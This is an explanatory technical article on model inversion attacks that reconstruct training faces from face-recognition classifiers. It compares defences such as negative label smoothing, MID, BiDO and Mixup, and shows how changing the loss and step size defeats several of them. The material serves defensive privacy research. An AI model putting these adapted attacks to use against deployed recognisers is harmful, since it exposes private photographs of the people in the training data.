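Negative label smoothing changes the target that training aims for. With $C$ classes and a smoothing factor $\alpha$, the targets for the correct class $c$ and for every other class $j$ are

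$$q_c = 1-\alpha+\frac{\alpha}{C}, \qquad q_j = \frac{\alpha}{C}$$

For 530 people and $\alpha = -0.05$, the target is about 1.05 for the right person and −0.0001 for each other person. No probability can reach 1.05, so training keeps raising the correct logit even when the network already gives the right person a probability close to 1. Struppek and colleagues phase in the smoothing after the first epochs because training is otherwise unstable.

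Their own tests already gave some evidence that the information survives. On low-resolution CelebA models, negative smoothing barely affected BREP-MI, the label-only attack, which doesn't use confidence scores. PLG-MI also kept its attack accuracy, but its images were poor and nearly identical, so that result is weaker evidence.

### The same settings at two levels of accuracy

Qiu and colleagues tested most of these defences in MIBench and found that the defences failed on highly accurate models. Their main defence tests used the first 100 people in FaceScrub. The table compares their Plug & Play results for networks with the same defence settings but different test accuracies.

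| Defence | Test accuracy, accurate model | Attack accuracy | Test accuracy, less accurate model | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 97.2% | 92.2% | 68.6% |
| MID | 96.7% | 100% | 88.2% | 56.8% |
| BiDO | 98.0% | 98.6% | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| TL-DMI | 97.6% | 99.4% | 89.2% | 31.6% |

None of the three defences protected the accurate models. Only TTS clearly lowered attack accuracy on them, to about 86%. TTS is a method related to RoLSS that trains the network normally, removes skip connections and then continues training.

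Some of the apparent protection in the less accurate models comes from their lost accuracy. Of two undefended networks, the one with test accuracy 6.3 points lower also had attack accuracy 28.6 points lower, or about 4.5 points of attack accuracy for each point of test accuracy. At that rate, the test accuracy lost with MID and BiDO would alone have lowered attack accuracy by 16 to 18 points, but it fell by only 10 to 12. TL-DMI lowered attack accuracy by 37 points, of which its lost test accuracy would explain 14. This is a crude estimate from two networks, but it suggests that MID and BiDO did little here except make the network less accurate.

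Qiu and colleagues conclude that current defences cannot reduce leakage without sacrificing performance, but their results for negative label smoothing don't fully support this. When they stopped training an undefended network early to lower its test accuracy to 86.1%, the attack reached 82.6%. Against a network trained with negative label smoothing, which had a slightly higher test accuracy of 86.9%, the attack reached only 32.0%.

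Negative smoothing failed to protect the accurate high-resolution models, where attack accuracies were 97.1% and 94.9%, but the smoothing factors were only −0.005 and −0.01. Struppek and colleagues had found that such weak smoothing protects much less than a factor of −0.05, with attack accuracies of 80.7% and 59.9% rather than 14.3%. Weak smoothing does not fully explain the failures, since Qiu and colleagues also report a poor result at −0.05 on a low-resolution model with 98.0% test accuracy.

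High accuracy does not always make the defence fail either. When Struppek and colleagues trained on 10 photographs per person, the undefended network had a test accuracy of 66%, and smoothing lowered attack accuracy from 42.6% to 32.9%. With 40 photographs per person, test accuracy was 92%, and smoothing lowered attack accuracy from 90.1% to 12.9%. The accurate MIBench models may have differed in some other way, perhaps in their initial weights.

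### High confidence in the wrong face

*Confidently Wrong* (November 2026) offers an explanation for three of the defences. The researchers tested each network on CelebA faces of people who were not in its training data, and averaged its confidence in the identity it predicted. The table gives the results for ResNet-152 models trained on FaceScrub. BiDO+ is a version of BiDO that also trains on strangers' faces to lower the network's confidence when it classifies them.

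| Defence | Test accuracy | Average confidence on strangers | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 0.42 | 85.9% |
| BiDO | 92.5% | 0.60 | 49.4% |
| MIDRE | 90.6% | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Negative smoothing | 92.2% | 0.90 | 16.0% |
| BiDO+ | 93.2% | 0.22 | 52.4% |
| TL-DMI | 91.7% | 0.48 | 25.9% |
| Trap-MID | 93.1% | 0.35 | 70.4% |

The attack starts its search from generated faces of strangers. An undefended network has low confidence that these faces show person 17, and its confidence grows as the face becomes more like hers. Networks defended with BiDO, MIDRE or negative smoothing also have high confidence across large regions of latent space that contain other people's faces. The search enters one of these regions early and stops there because the gradient shrinks. The researchers call this premature saturation.

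Eight versions of each of the three defences were trained, with comparable test accuracy. Within each defence, the versions that were more confident about strangers had lower attack accuracy, with correlations between −0.91 and −0.96.

To test cause and effect, they divided the logits by a number $T$ before the softmax. This temperature scaling softens the confidences but leaves every predicted label unchanged. As $T$ rose from 4 to 35, confidence on strangers fell from 0.90 to 0.37 and attack accuracy rose from 29% to 84% (the introduction gives the starting accuracy as 24%). Sharpening an undefended network's outputs lowered attack accuracy from 90% to 56%. An attacker with the weights can easily get round the defence by raising $T$.

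The size of the jump is puzzling, though. By default, Plug & Play uses the Poincaré loss, which divides the logits by the sum of their absolute values. Making every logit 35 times smaller doesn't change the result of that division or the gradients that guide the search. Temperature could then affect only the two selection stages, which use confidence. When Struppek and colleagues had an ordinary network choose among images optimised on a negatively smoothed one, attack accuracy rose only from 14.4% to 17.8%. Better starting faces would also help, but probably not enough to explain a gain of 55 points. The temperature test may have used a different loss.

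BiDO+ cut confidence on strangers from 0.60 to 0.22, but attack accuracy rose by only three points. Overconfidence therefore seems to explain little of BiDO's protection, despite the strong correlation. TL-DMI also resists the attack, although it is not much more confident about strangers than an undefended network. *Confidently Wrong* treats overconfidence as one of several ways a network can resist the attack.

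### A different loss and larger steps

If a search stalls because the network is already certain, the attacker can choose a loss that keeps pushing. Smith and colleagues took negative label smoothing from the defence and used it in the attack. With ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient on the target logit is only about −0.01 at 99% confidence. A smoothing factor of −0.05 raises the target from 1 to about 1.05, so the gradient becomes

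$$p_c - q_c = 0.99 - 1.05 = -0.06$$

At 99.99% confidence, the gradient on the target logit is −0.0001 with the unsmoothed loss and −0.05 with the smoothed loss, which is 500 times larger in magnitude. The smoothed loss also lowers every other logit slightly at any confidence.

They used either this loss or plain cross-entropy and raised the learning rate tenfold to 0.05, without changing the generator or the network under attack. The larger steps may matter as much as the loss, because Plug & Play's optimiser already compensates for much of a shrinking gradient. Struppek and colleagues had found that on a negatively smoothed network the gradient keeps changing direction, with consecutive steps often at right angles or opposed, and that switching to cross-entropy did not fix this. Larger steps might carry the search over small bumps that would trap it if the steps were smaller.

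The table shows results for ResNet-152 models trained on FaceScrub. "Strongest attack" is the best of the standard attack and the two adapted ones. The last two columns show how much protection each defence gives, measured as the drop in attack accuracy, in points, relative to the undefended network.

| Defence | Standard attack | Strongest attack | Protection, standard | Protection, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
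| None | 82.3% | 96.9% | | |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% | 6.9 | 9.3 |
| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% | 43.2 | 37.9 |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 67.2 | 51.0 |
| RoLSS | 47.4% | 63.1% | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| MIDRE | 45.6% | 70.4% | 36.7 | 26.5 |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 42.2 | 9.6 |
| Negative smoothing | 10.5% | 69.2% | 71.8 | 27.7 |

Most of the protection from Trap-MID and negative smoothing disappeared, so those defences had mainly made the search harder. FaceNet distances fell from 0.98 to 0.78 for Trap-MID and from 1.22 to 0.80 for negative smoothing, close to the 0.81 for the standard attack on an undefended network.

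TL-DMI, MID and RoLSS kept most of their protection. This could mean that less information is left in the networks, or that these two changes to the attack were the wrong ones for extracting it. Lower test accuracy also explains part of the protection from RoLSS (88.6%) and TL-DMI (89.1%), compared with 94.3% without a defence. MID's figure depends heavily on who trained the network, as Struppek and colleagues had measured an attack accuracy of 92.0% on their own MID network with the standard attack.

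No adapted attack was best against every defence. Against negative smoothing, the smoothed loss reached 69.2% and plain cross-entropy 46.7%. Against Trap-MID, both worked about equally well. Against BiDO, plain cross-entropy with large steps did worse than the standard attack. Smith and colleagues always changed the loss and the learning rate together, so their results do not separate the two effects.

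A ranking of defences on one dataset is evidently a poor guide to their ranking on another. On CelebA, the adapted attacks raised attack accuracy on the undefended network from 45.9% to 69.5%, but on the negatively smoothed ResNet-152 only from 34.0% to 35.9%. Negative smoothing therefore looks more protective there after adaptation than before. With MID, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 78.1%, which is higher than on the undefended network.

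The same changes raised the accuracy of IF-GMI, the attack that adjusts features inside the generator, from 8.7% to 53.2% against negative smoothing, but lowered it against most other networks. Even without them, IF-GMI reached 77.4% against MIDRE and 93.5% against BiDO, more than any version of Plug & Play.

### Scoring the same images twice

Smith and colleagues also trained a second evaluation classifier adversarially, on photographs altered to make it misclassify them, so that it relies more on features that survive small changes to the image. They then used both classifiers to score the same saved reconstructions from the standard attack.

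Switching from the ordinary classifier to the adversarially trained one changed the score most for a target model that had itself been trained adversarially. The ordinary classifier assigned 43.0% of that model's reconstructions to the right person, and the adversarially trained classifier assigned 90.1%. The same switch lowered the undefended network's score from 82.3% to 46.3%. It also lowered the scores of most defended networks on FaceScrub, including Trap-MID (from 40.1% to 23.2%) and MID (from 39.1% to 21.9%).

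Adversarial training appears to protect a network when the ordinary classifier scores the reconstructions, but the adversarially trained classifier's scores suggest that the network leaks almost twice as much as an undefended one. Smith and colleagues treat neither result as the truth, because two adversarially trained networks may simply classify images similarly, as two ordinary ones do. Measured with FaceNet, reconstructions from the adversarially trained model were an average distance of 0.85 from the private photographs, slightly further than the 0.81 for the undefended network. This small difference is hard to reconcile with either classifier's score. Human judgements would help, but Smith and colleagues did not collect any.

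### Two results for Mixup

Mixup is an ordinary training technique that blends pairs of photographs and their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

An image made of 70% of one person and 30% of another gets a label divided in the same proportions. Developers use these blended images and labels to improve accuracy on new data.

*Confidently Wrong* recommends Mixup as a defence. On a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, Mixup cut the attack accuracy of Plug & Play from 85.93% to 10.93% and lowered test accuracy by less than two points. Attack accuracy was lowest with Mixup in seven of eight settings, which covered two datasets, two architectures and two attacks. The network's confidence on people it was not trained on fell to 0.27, below that of the undefended network. Soft labels alone do not explain the effect, because positive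 label smoothing also softens the labels but left attack accuracy at 86.27%.

Smith and colleagues had tested Mixup a month earlier and found it a much weaker defence. On CelebA, the standard attack reached 25.6% accuracy and an adapted attack reached 66.8%, almost as high as the 69.5% for an undefended network. On FaceScrub, adapting the attack raised its accuracy from 48.8% to 90.6%.

The two papers used different strengths of Mixup. Both draw $\lambda$ from a $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution, with $\alpha = 0.4$ for Smith and colleagues and 2.5 in *Confidently Wrong*. On average, the less visible photograph makes up about 16% of the blend at $\alpha = 0.4$ and about 33% at 2.5. Stronger mixing could well protect better, and the standard attack was much less successful against it.

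*Confidently Wrong* did not test its Mixup networks against an attack adapted to the defence. Its second attack, PPDG, fine-tunes the generator but otherwise follows the same procedure as Plug & Play. The paper reports that gradients are smaller under Mixup than on an undefended network and that reconstructions stay further from the target. A stalled search would produce both results. Until someone attacks a network trained with $\alpha = 2.5$ using a different loss and larger steps, the 10.93% is better read as a result about Plug & Play's default settings than as evidence that the model is private.

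### What the protection costs

The test accuracy lost to a defence varies with the dataset. In *Confidently Wrong*, MIDRE lowered accuracy by 5.8 points on FaceScrub and 15.0 on CelebA, and TL-DMI lowered it by 4.7 and 16.3. In tests by Smith and colleagues, RoLSS lowered the test accuracy of a CelebA ResNet-152 from 84.5% to 53.7%, and RoLSS-SSF lowered it to 42.8%. Attack accuracy on these two networks never exceeded 7.2%, but they are of little use as face recognisers because they are wrong about half the time.

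Some defences also make a network easier to fool. Smith and colleagues' undefended FaceScrub ResNet-152 classified 85.3% of images correctly when an adversary could change each pixel value by up to 0.0005, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy was 85.0% with MIDRE, 78.4% with negative smoothing, and 0% with TL-DMI or Trap-MID.

Smith and colleagues argue that this trade-off is general. They fitted a regression to 16 undefended, MID, BiDO and TL-DMI networks and used it to predict leakage from 32 others. The typical error was 28 percentage points with the standard attack and classifier. It fell to 16 with adapted attacks and the adversarially trained classifier, but that is still large. Trap-MID also fits the trade-off poorly. Its FaceScrub network lost all of its robustness at this level, yet 87.3% of reconstructions still succeeded, so losing robustness does not by itself protect privacy.

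*Confidently Wrong* divides the robust accuracy a defence loses by the reduction in attack accuracy. On the FaceScrub ResNet-152, Mixup lost 0.12 points of robust accuracy for each point of reduction in attack accuracy, against 1.30 for anti-adversarial training, which deliberately makes networks fragile. The ratio is only as reliable as the attack used to measure the reduction. Applying the formula to the figures of Smith and colleagues for weaker Mixup gives 0.19 with the standard attack and about 1.0 with the strongest. Mixup then has no advantage over anti-adversarial training, for which the strongest attack gives 0.94 because attack accuracy stayed at 5.8% even when the attack was adapted.

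Overconfidence also makes it harder for a watchlist system to reject people who are not on its list, which it usually does by requiring a minimum confidence. *Confidently Wrong* set this minimum so that 95% of photographs of known people would pass. At that setting, the undefended network accepted 19.4% of strangers, compared with 23.0% for BiDO, 27.8% for MIDRE and 97.6% for negative smoothing.

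That last figure depends on where the threshold lies, so it doesn't show that negative smoothing is useless for such a system. The smoothed network still gave a known person's photograph higher confidence than a stranger's in 93.7% of comparisons, about the same as the undefended network. Together, the two figures imply that a threshold accepting 90% of photographs of known people would accept fewer than 30% of strangers. The owner could therefore prevent many of the false matches by turning away a few more legitimate users. The risk of false matches would be much greater if the owner fixed the threshold at, say, 99% confidence without checking how the network treats strangers.

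### What a defence test has to include

Developers have sometimes tested their defences against attackers who know about them, but mostly with attacks aimed at the defence's specific mechanism. According to Smith and colleagues, the developers of MIDRE tested it against an attacker who knew which parts of the images had been erased in training, and this knowledge did not help the attacker. Struppek and colleagues tested negative smoothing against attacks with a higher learning rate and attacks with cross-entropy loss, but never combined the two, and so missed the weakness. A test should therefore vary the loss, the learning rate and the number of steps in combination, and use at least two different attacks. Smith and colleagues tried only one larger learning rate, and they expect that trying several would help the attacker further.

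Researchers also need to adapt the attack to the undefended control. Adaptation raised attack accuracy on the four undefended networks by 9 to 24 points, so adapting the attack only to the defended network understates the protection that remains. A second control, whose training is stopped early to match the defended network's test accuracy, separates the effect of the defence from that of a worse classifier. Qiu and colleagues used such a control for negative smoothing, but not in their comparison of MID, BiDO and TL-DMI.

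More than one evaluator should also judge the reconstructed images, including at least one with no training on the private photographs, such as FaceNet or a panel of people. Alongside the attack results, testers should report the model's accuracy on known people, its accuracy under small adversarial changes, and the share of strangers it accepts at the threshold the owner intends to use.

A defence that passes has been shown to withstand only the attacks that were tried, whereas differential privacy limits every attack. An owner who relies on a defence tested this way should expect to repeat the test whenever a stronger attack appears, and retraining cannot protect a network whose weights have already leaked.
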